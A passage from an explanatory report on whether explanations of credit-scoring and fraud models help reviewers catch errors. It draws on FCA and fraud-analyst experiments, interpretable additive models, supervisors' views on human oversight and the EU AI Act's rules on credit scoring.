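A firm could find such faults by backtesting each group of cases separately, but this method covers every input at once. The firm still has to wait for outcomes, which a trading desk gets the next day but a lender may not get for a year.

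## Whether people who read explanations catch errors

A faithful explanation can show clear signs of an error and still not help, because the reader may miss them, or notice them and follow the model anyway. Researchers test for both problems by showing people a mix of right and wrong model decisions and counting how many wrong ones they catch.

### Five credit decisions and four explanations

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test on lending, an online experiment for the FCA with 8,860 UK adults. Each person imagined applying for a credit card five times. Each time, they saw the applicant's true details, the lender's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for right answers.

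The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers trained on real credit files to predict missed payments. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the details of each case. A collection here means a debt that a lender has passed to debt collectors within the past two years.

| Applicant | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No collections or late payments, income of £40,000 | Accepted | None |
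| Four collections, one late payment, income of £21,117 | Rejected | None |
| No collections or late payments, income of £40,000 | Rejected | False record: the algorithm's data showed one collection |
| One collection, income of £180,000 | Rejected | The algorithm considered only the collection |
| One late payment, income of £280,000 | Rejected | The algorithm ignored income |

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation:

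- A description of the data listed all six available inputs, the average for past applicants and the source of each figure, with nothing about how the algorithm used them.
- A list of the inputs used showed only those the algorithm had considered for this applicant, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt.
- A combined version added the averages and sources to that list.
- The fullest version also gave the exact rule, for example that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 collections.

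The first column of figures below gives the share of people who judged each decision correctly after reading the description of the data. The other columns give the difference from that share, in percentage points.

| Decision | Description of data | Inputs used | Combined | Combined, with exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
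| Right rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| False record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Only one input considered | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Income ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The list of inputs gave people more detail about the logic than the description of the data did. It raised detection of the false record by 2 points but lowered detection of the two logic errors by an average of 8.5 points. If the two logic errors are equally common, people shown the list would catch more errors overall only when false records cause more than about 81% of a lender's errors (8.5 ÷ 10.5).

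The list helped people with false data more than the 2-point difference in detection rates suggests. After each challenge, people picked a reason from a menu, and the lender had warned that it would reconsider only for a valid reason. Among those who challenged the false record, 80% of the people who saw the list correctly blamed the data, compared with 69% of those who saw the description. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that about 75% of all the people who saw the list both caught the error and identified it, compared with 63% of all those who saw the description. For the ignored income, the same calculation gives 16% with the list and 31% with the description.

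### How far the results apply to a bank

Belton and colleagues gave every group an explanation because they thought they would learn little from asking people to judge a decision with no information about how the lender had made it. Their results therefore show that some explanations work better than others, but not that any works better than none.

The 92% for the false record is also higher than a bank could expect from its own staff. The applicant's true details were on the same screen, so anyone who compared the two could see the mismatch. An underwriter usually has only the file, and if it contains someone else's late payments, nothing on the screen contradicts them. The result is a better guide to how well applicants who know their own history would catch such an error.

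Whether the rejection in the income case was wrong is debatable. The researchers called a decision wrong when it differed from their own prediction of whether the person would miss a payment. This applicant earned £280,000 but had used 80% of a £2,000 credit limit and paid off only 2% of the debt, so some people may have thought it through and accepted the rejection. That makes the 51% hard to interpret, although it doesn't explain why the four groups differed.

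Errors were also far more common in the study than in real lending, with three in five decisions wrong. Suppose 20 of a lender's 1,000 decisions are wrong because the algorithm considered only one input. If reviewers performed as well as the people who read the description of the data, they would catch about 15 of these errors. They would also challenge about 5% of the 980 correct decisions, or 49, so only about one challenge in four would be justified. Reviewers might do worse in practice, because people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

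### Why more detail about the logic did harm

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that errors are harder to spot when there is more to read. For the applicant with the false record, the description of the data had six rows, while the list of inputs had only one, which contained the error. This fits the small improvement in catching false data. The researchers add that the advantage could disappear with an algorithm that uses many inputs, because the list would then be long too.

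*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which people who could see a model's inner workings were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The amount of information can't explain the logic errors, though, because people did worse with the list of inputs than with the longer description of the data. The second hypothesis is that describing the logic leads people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. An applicant with one collection does have more than 0.5, so the rejection looks right to anyone who only applies the rule.

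A simpler possibility is also that people missed the logic errors because they lost a useful comparison, and not because they had learned about the logic. The description of the data showed the applicant's income of £180,000 next to an average of £43,166. The other three explanations left income out of the table because the algorithm had not used it. Income still appeared in the applicant's profile, but without the average.

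The best evidence for the second hypothesis avoids this problem because it compares the two fullest explanations, which differed only in whether they included the exact rule. Adding the rule reduced detection from 71% to 59% when the algorithm considered only one input, from 36% to 31% when it ignored income, and from 95% to 93% for the false record. The rule did not affect how people judged the two correct decisions. The first drop is large, and the missing income row can't explain it because both versions lacked that row. But the researchers did not design the experiment to find out how people reason, and they call their hypotheses speculative.

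A reader who knows the rule still has to find a reason to reject it. At Bank of America, test results provided that reason.

### Confidence without better judgement

The groups that caught fewer errors were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. In those groups, 76% to 78% of people were confident, compared with 72% of those who read the description of the data. They were also more likely to think the information was sufficient (74% to 78%, compared with 62%).

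People who saw how important each input was did learn from it, and were 16 to 18 points better at naming the most important one. But only 34% of those who saw the exact rule understood that the algorithm's role was to flag risky applications for a person to review, compared with 46% of those who read the description of the data.

A lender that asked customers which explanation they preferred would therefore probably choose one that made them worse at catching the lender's mistakes. Belton and colleagues recommend measuring people's decisions instead of relying on what they say about an explanation.

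### Two studies of fraud analysts

Two studies from the early 2020s tested whether professionals do better than the public, both using the same three fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed past payments to a large online retailer that already used a fraud model. The model approved or declined most payments automatically, and the analysts mainly saw those with scores in between.

In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues gave the analysts information in three stages. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six most important inputs. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from decision trees.

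The analysts judged 62% of payments correctly without the model's score and 51% with it. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. With explanations, their accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%. The researchers credited the explanations with recovering much of the lost accuracy, but in their tests the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts were at least as accurate with no help from the model, though they took 60 seconds per payment, compared with 43 to 50 seconds with explanations.

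Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and the analysts could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

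The researchers measured results in money, because accuracy is misleading when fraud is uncommon. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any of the seven groups. In the researchers' formula, missing a fraud on a $100 payment loses $300, including penalties and the extra fraud it attracts. Blocking an honest customer's $100 payment costs $80, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future purchases. The table gives total losses as a share of what the retailer would have earned with perfect decisions. The average times include ten minutes of a senior analyst's time for each escalated payment.

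| What the analysts saw | Value lost | Average time, seconds | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Also SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
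| Also random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Also irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts much faster but did not significantly change the financial outcome of their decisions. None of the explanations reduced losses compared with the score alone, and the random inputs did about as well as the real methods. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts down. At 2,000 reviews a day, SHAP's extra 16 seconds per payment would add about nine hours of staff time, more than one analyst's full working day.

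The analysts caught fewer frauds with every kind of explanation, real or fake. In 100 payments of $100 each, including 15 frauds, analysts with SHAP would miss about 1.6 more frauds than with the score alone, costing $490, and block about 1.2 fewer honest customers, saving $95. Each group had only about 75 frauds, so these differences may be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

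Explanations again raised confidence. The analysts were completely sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They recognised that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information lower in the groups that received them, but this made no clear difference to their decisions.

The study had only three analysts, although they were the retailer's entire team for this work. They also went through the stages in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end, which may be why the fake ones slowed them down less than SHAP did. Because the analysts mainly saw payments with uncertain predictions, the study doesn't show whether explanations would help them catch errors in the model's confident predictions.

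### Noticing a bias and following it anyway

In all of these experiments, it is hard to tell whether people failed to notice an error or noticed it and did nothing. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) measured noticing and acting separately in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 members of the public to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

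For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender directly. For others, it used the applicant's university and counted attendance at a women's college against the applicant. The explanations showed how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. They came directly from the weights of a simple formula, so they were unlikely to misdescribe the model.

People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair if they saw an explanation that listed gender than if they saw no explanation, but an explanation that listed the university did not make them more likely to recognise it. In both cases, people with explanations approved fewer women than people without them did. Even those who could see the bias followed it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people justify the model's predictions to themselves instead of questioning them.

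In this experiment, people without specialist knowledge did not notice that the university was a stand-in for gender, and seeing the explanation made their own decisions less fair. This is a serious problem for the argument that explanations are most useful when a model is right for the wrong reasons.

A specific warning helped people who had explanations. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model favoured men, and told some of those in the university groups which colleges were women's colleges. People with explanations then approved more women. Without explanations, the same information made people more aware of the indirect bias but did not significantly change how fair their decisions were. Explanations may therefore help someone who already knows what is wrong to see which predictions to overrule. In the planted-fault experiments with image models, a warning also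 helped only with one kind of explanation.

### Why higher accuracy can hide missed errors

Some experiments find that explanations improve people's decisions, but this may be because people agree more often with a model that is usually right. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for following a model when it is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice with and without explanations written in ordinary sentences. When the advice was right, explanations increased the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of people overruled it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

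If a model with these results were right 90% of the time, the share of correct final decisions would be 0.9 × 69.9% + 0.1 × 40.0% = 66.9% without explanations and 0.9 × 74.6% + 0.1 × 37.7% = 70.9% with them. Overall accuracy would improve by four points even though staff caught no more of the model's errors. To find out whether explanations help staff catch errors, a firm has to look separately at the cases the model got wrong.

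Fluent text may make overreliance worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust in the system is low, so that they reduce excessive doubt without adding to excessive trust. The risk of overreliance matters more as firms use language models, which can write a convincing justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

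People often follow wrong AI advice even after forming their own view. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. They could therefore tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but a bank that relied on them to catch the AI's errors would miss many.

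### Better explanations and trained readers

Supporters of explanations can reasonably reply that these experiments tested poor explanations on untrained people. A SHAP list was not designed to help a fraud analyst, and a person who judges five imaginary credit-card applications has no chance to learn.

Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough to help people catch AI errors. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 members of the public eight practice loan applications and told them the right answer after each. The participants then judged eight more, of which the AI got three wrong. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction without an explanation, and the rest saw its prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. SHAP explanations did not significantly improve accuracy by the researchers' preset standard.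 The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect, since people followed confident predictions more often.

Counterfactual explanations looked more promising. In follow-up analyses, people who saw them were more accurate overall, although they found the explanations harder to understand. The estimates imply that most of the gain came on applications the AI had misjudged, which is where a lender needs it. But the researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test, and each group had about 48 people, so the result needs to be replicated before a lender relies on it.

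The fraud analysts wanted to check each reason in an explanation easily against the rest of the payment data, and to see how accurate similar explanations had been in the past. One suggested putting everything important in a single window to avoid scrolling. The analysts also pointed out that they normally get regular feedback on their mistakes at work, which the experiment did not provide. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose a study in which analysts train with explanations and receive a performance review before the measurements begin.

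The FCA experiment suggests that explanations could also be improved by listing the inputs the algorithm did not use as well as those it did, with the average for past applicants next to each. A line reading "annual income: £280,000, not considered" would point directly to the error that only about half of people caught. Belton and colleagues did not test this kind of explanation, and the list would be unwieldy for a model with hundreds of inputs.

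Validators might also do much better than any of these participants, because their job is to question whether a rule makes sense. They can look at thousands of cases and spend days following up a suspicion with other tests. None of these experiments measured that kind of work. The evidence against explanations is therefore strongest for quick reviews of individual decisions, which is also where firms most often rely on a person to check a model's output as a safeguard.

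A firm can test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their normal work. It gives half the reviewers explanations and compares how many errors each group catches. With 200 planted errors in each group, a rise from 64% to 74% would be a little over two standard deviations, enough to be fairly sure the explanations helped. The planted errors need to include bad logic as well as false data, and they should be rare enough that reviewers don't come to expect them. The firm also has to remove the planted cases before they affect customers.

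### Supervisors' doubts about human review

Many firms present a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what a system does, as their main protection against its errors. Some supervisors began to question this in 2026. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

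In a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden suggested that regulators may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability, and said the Bank was considering market-wide limits or kill switches for trading.

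The arithmetic supports Breeden. If a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day and each takes one minute to check, the bank needs about 42 full-time reviewers. They would have to work quickly and would rarely come across an error. The experiments give little reason to think explanations would make up for this.

Breeden's argument is about agents, and it is weaker when there are fewer decisions and more time for each. An underwriter who reviews 20 borderline loans a day has time to call the applicant and ask about a surprising figure. The underwriter can also use local knowledge that the model lacks, whether or not the model's output comes with an explanation.

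According to Legal 500, in October 2026 the FCA still included human oversight in its account of good practice, along with risk-based controls and senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems.

A senior manager who is accountable for a model doesn't have to read thousands of explanations, because they can order backtests, set limits and pause the model. But accountability alone doesn't ensure that anyone detects errors, and it fails if the manager ignores a known problem, as happened at Bank of America. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, which should make it harder for a firm to keep such a problem to itself.

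## Models built to be readable, and what supervisors ask for

A lender can avoid unfaithful explanations by using a model simple enough for people to read. Financial supervisors rarely insist on such models, but they generally expect firms to be able to explain the models behind their most important decisions.

### Scorecards, small trees and additive models

The oldest readable model in lending is the scorecard. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces statistical credit scoring back to Durand's 1941 work on instalment loans. A typical scorecard uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of default. Lenders often turn the weights into points that a clerk could add by hand. A small decision tree, like the one in the FCA's experiment, is a short series of questions, and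 a reader can follow any applicant from the first question to the decision.

Fixed weights are crude. With a single weight for income, an extra $1,000 has the same effect on the log-odds of someone earning $20,000 as on those of someone earning $200,000. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds of default = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(credit use) + …

Each curve shows how much its input adds to the score at every value. The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the software builds an EBM. The software fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only one input, does the same with the next input, and cycles through the inputs for up to ten thousand iterations. Each step is small, so the order of the inputs hardly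 matters. The developer can also add terms for pairs of inputs, such as debt and income.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that because the score is a plain sum, each input's contribution to an applicant's score is exact. Unlike general-purpose versions of SHAP, the software doesn't have to sample combinations of inputs.

Developers can also constrain a curve, for example so that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. Gradient-boosting software can enforce the same constraint on a model with hundreds of trees. A firm therefore doesn't need a readable model to rule out a fault it has already thought of, though reading the curves helps it find others.

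### Correcting one curve

Suppose a lender trains an additive model on 50,000 past loans, and a validator plots its curve for missed payments. The last column gives the predicted risk for an applicant who is typical in every other way.

| Missed payments | Past borrowers | Curve value | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 6,500 | 0.70 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1,300 | 1.20 | 6.4% |
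| 3 | 150 | 1.60 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 14 | 0.40 | 3.0% |
| 5 or more | 36 | 2.10 | 14.3% |

The curve dips at four missed payments. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 5%, it will reject applicants with two or three missed payments and accept those with four. The model learned this from only 14 borrowers, none of whom defaulted. Even if their true risk was 11.5%, there was an 18% chance that all 14 would repay (0.885¹⁴), so the dip may well be luck.

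The validator can have the developer raise the value at four to 1.85, halfway between its neighbours, which gives a risk of 11.5%. The rest of the model stays the same, so the lender knows exactly whose scores will change. In a model with hundreds of trees, the dip might also depend on other inputs, and developers would usually have to retrain the model, which could change every applicant's score.

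The validator should first ask whether the dip could be real. Perhaps the lender's collections team puts people on a repayment plan after the fourth missed payment, and the plan works. The validator can't tell from the curve alone, but someone in collections probably knows.

A backtest would be unlikely to find this fault. If the next 50,000 loans included another 14 such borrowers, the model would predict 0.4 defaults and the lender could expect 1.6, too few to show that the model is wrong. Reading a model is therefore most useful where there are too few cases for outcomes to reveal an error. Because such borrowers are rare, the fault also costs little (about $10,000 of expected losses on those 14 loans, at $6,000 per default), unless people with four missed payments find out that this lender accepts them.

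### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. It criticizes building a black box, a model that is secret or too complicated for people to follow, and then explaining it with a separate method. Rudin warns that this will perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

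According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, machine learning developed for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, while in high-stakes decisions even one error could be too many. That standard makes sense to a family wrongly refused a mortgage, but a lender can't work to it, because every lending model makes mistakes and lenders set their prices to cover the expected losses.

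Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rao's proof supports this for any explanation much simpler than the model. The premise is sound, but an imperfect explanation can still point a reviewer to the right record.

The tutorial advises firms to aim for a readable model that is as accurate as a black box. It expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and criticizes most people for never trying to build a readable alternative.

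The argument that readable models help catch errors also assumes that people who can read a model will notice what is wrong with it. This is its weakest assumption, because people in the FCA's experiment who saw the exact rule caught fewer errors in the logic, though they were not trained validators.

If a readable model is just as accurate, though, even a small chance of catching more errors is a good reason to choose it. So the case for readable models depends mostly on how much accuracy a lender gives up by using one.

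### How much accuracy a lender gives up

The gap is much larger for traditional scorecards than for modern additive models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones) improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. For additive models, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites 2023 tests in which the EBM performed about as well as black-box gradient boosting.

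*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) provides more precise figures, comparing six methods on 40 datasets from many fields. LightGBM and XGBoost are popular forms of gradient boosting.

| Method | Average AUC, 24 real datasets | Average AUC, all 40 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| EBM (additive) | 0.908 | 0.919 |

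The EBM's overall lead came from the other 16 datasets, which were artificial. On the real data, it was 0.14 points behind LightGBM. Two readable models that were more compact trailed the three leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points on average across all 40 datasets, so a model that is compact as well as readable loses more accuracy. These averages don't show the gap on credit data, where AUCs are often much lower.

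To estimate what such gaps cost, suppose 500 of a lender's 10,000 applicants would default, and the lender rejects the 20% its model scores as riskiest. If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.75 rejects 260 of the 500, and one with an AUC of 0.79 rejects 294. At $6,000 per default, the weaker model's 34 extra defaults cost $204,000, or about $41,000 a day for a lender with 2,000 applicants a day.

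The lender described earlier had a fault that cost $24,000 a day. A scorecard four points behind the best model would cost more than that every day, so even catching such a fault immediately would not make up the difference. An additive model 0.14 points behind would cost only about $1,400 a day, or $500,000 a year. It would pay for itself if its curves helped staff cut a total of 21 days a year from the duration of such faults. The studies that compare accuracy do not measure whether readable models help staff end faults sooner.

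A lender can also compromise by using penalised logistic tree regression, a 2022 method that adds effects extracted from decision trees to a logistic regression. The resulting model has more terms than a scorecard, but a validator can still go through its list of weights.

### Errors that readable models still hide

Like post-hoc explanations, the curves of a readable model don't show that an input is false or that borrowers now behave differently.

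When inputs are correlated, the curves can mislead. Suppose card debt and the share of available credit in use always rise together, and each step up in both adds 0.3 to the log-odds of default. The software could assign all 0.3 to debt, 0.15 to each, or 0.5 to debt and −0.2 to credit use. All three produce the same scores, but in the last, using more credit appears to make borrowers safer.

A validator might take this for a fault and flatten the credit-use curve. Someone five steps up, whose risk was correctly 8.4%, would then get a score of 19.9%. So before editing an input's curve by hand, the validator should check which other inputs are correlated with that input. Retraining the model with a limit on the curve is safer, because the software can adjust the debt curve to match.

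A readable model can also be too large to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once. An additive model with 40 inputs has 40 curves, and 780 possible pairs of inputs if the developer allows interactions. An underwriter can't study all the curves in ten minutes, though a validator with a week can.

And a rule can be perfectly clear and still wrong, as Bank of America's 20-point threshold was.

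### What financial supervisors ask for

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. They treat explainability as a matter of degree. When a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, the answer may be "yes, to a certain extent". How explainable a model must be depends on its use. A model that decides who gets insurance needs to be more explainable than one that sorts internal documents.

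They found that few national guidelines mention explainability, but that many imply it by requiring banks to document a model's logic and have independent staff test whether it is sound. Read strictly, such rules could exclude deep neural networks, including some that perform better than simpler models. A model that is hard to explain also tends to get a higher risk rating, and the guidelines call for more checks on riskier models, so explanation matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

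The paper's first suggestion is modest. Developers who choose a complicated model should have to show how much better it performs than a simple one in a range of scenarios. The more controversial suggestion is to allow some models that fall short of the explainability standard, on three conditions:

- The model is clearly and significantly better than simpler ones.
- It falls only slightly short of the standard.
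- The firm adds safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether outputs are stable, closer monitoring, human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions.

For uses that could seriously harm customers or the firm, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. Banks gain when the models that set their capital requirements produce a low figure, so supervisors could allow complex models there only for certain types of loan or set a stricter minimum for the result. These are the paper's proposals and don't bind any supervisor.

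Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, issued principles for model risk in May 2023. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The PRA counts a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex, and expects banks to tell users about each model's merits and limitations.

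The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gave more specific advice in July 2025. It wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations from insurers, especially where an AI system materially affects customers or solvency. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. It could also use a complex system with an explanation tool such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising the tool's limits. If the risks are high or the tools aren't good enough, the insurer could consider a simpler model. If it keeps the complex one, it should add and document other controls, such as better data management and human oversight.

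### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The high-risk category includes scores that a credit agency sells to lenders, according to *Essential Services*, a help page from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It excludes systems that a bank uses only to monitor its existing loans for its own risk management. A bank could therefore have two similar default models, with only one subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

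Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documents and logs, design for human oversight, and meet accuracy and robustness standards. A bank that uses such a system must follow the instructions, check the input data it controls, monitor the system and appoint competent people to oversee it. Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI*, a Polish newspaper article, adds that even if the supplier has a certificate, the bank must still check that the cut-offs and data suit its own customers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes a rule under which a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess borrowers would take on the developer's duties too.

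These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns firms not to plan on another delay, because the new date doesn't depend on whether technical standards are ready.

The Act covers systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. This could discourage repairs, because a lender with an old, flawed model might prefer to add another overlay rather than redesign the model and bring it under the Act.

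It is also unclear whether the Act covers ordinary scorecards. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation from the definition of AI, and mentions linear and logistic regression in the same paragraph. German banks and insurers take this to exclude their regression scorecards. They argue in the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) that anyone can trace how such models reach a result, and they worry that EU officials are reconsidering. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reads the paragraph more narrowly. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the exclusion applies only when regression is used for optimisation, so a regression that scores borrowers is covered.

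If the banks are right, lenders will have a reason to keep their scorecards even where a better model exists. An additive model would probably be treated like other machine-learning models because it uses machine learning to fit its curves, even though a validator can read those curves nearly as easily as a scorecard's points.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

Finding errors is only one purpose of an explanation. A person refused a loan may want to know why, whether the refusal was lawful and what to do differently next time. The lender owes that person a true and usable answer even if the decision was right, so the evidence that explanations rarely help staff catch errors is not a reason to withhold them from customers.

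Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can use the right before then.

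The EU's data-protection law already gives applicants some protection by restricting fully automated decisions with serious effects. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives the score a decisive role. According to AlgoSoc, the AI Act's right to an explanation matters only where data-protection law doesn't already provide one.

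Giving applicants the reasons for a decision can also help them find errors that staff can't see. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people who don't know why a decision was made can't challenge it when it is wrong. The FCA's results on false records are consistent with this argument.

The explanation has to contain the right details, though. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from the insurance supervisors' paper, in which a driver learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. This explanation may satisfy a customer who is curious about the price, but it leaves out the two accidents on file, so a driver who has never had an accident would not know the record was wrong.

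Supervisors and auditors need a different kind of explanation, one that covers the model's assumptions, test results and known weaknesses. These details would be of little use to the driver.

### Whether a firm can control what it can't explain

Some supervisors believe that a firm can't control a model it doesn't understand. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks that a third-party model they don't fully understand is not fit for purpose. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, has pointed out that nobody can critically assess results they can't understand, explain or reproduce. A model may also pass every test and then fail in conditions the tests did not include. Someone who can read the model can at least see in advance what score it would give an applicant unlike any in the data.

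Those who put more weight on tested performance reply that people safely use many things they can't explain, and that a ban would have costs too. If a complex fraud model catches $10,000 more fraud a day than a readable one, customers and the bank lose that money every day the complex model is banned. Order limits and kill switches also work even when no one understands the fault. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean toward this view but would keep the exceptions narrow.

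Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of model in mind. A card-fraud model makes millions of predictions, and the bank learns within months how most of them turned out, so tests provide strong evidence. A model of how large companies default in a deep recession may have only a handful of relevant cases, too few to show whether it is right. Experts then have to judge whether the model's logic makes sense, so they need to be able to follow it.

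Firms can't choose a readable version of a large language model. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A bank that wants to use a language model to answer customers' questions about fees has to rely on tests, checks of each answer and limits on what the system can do.
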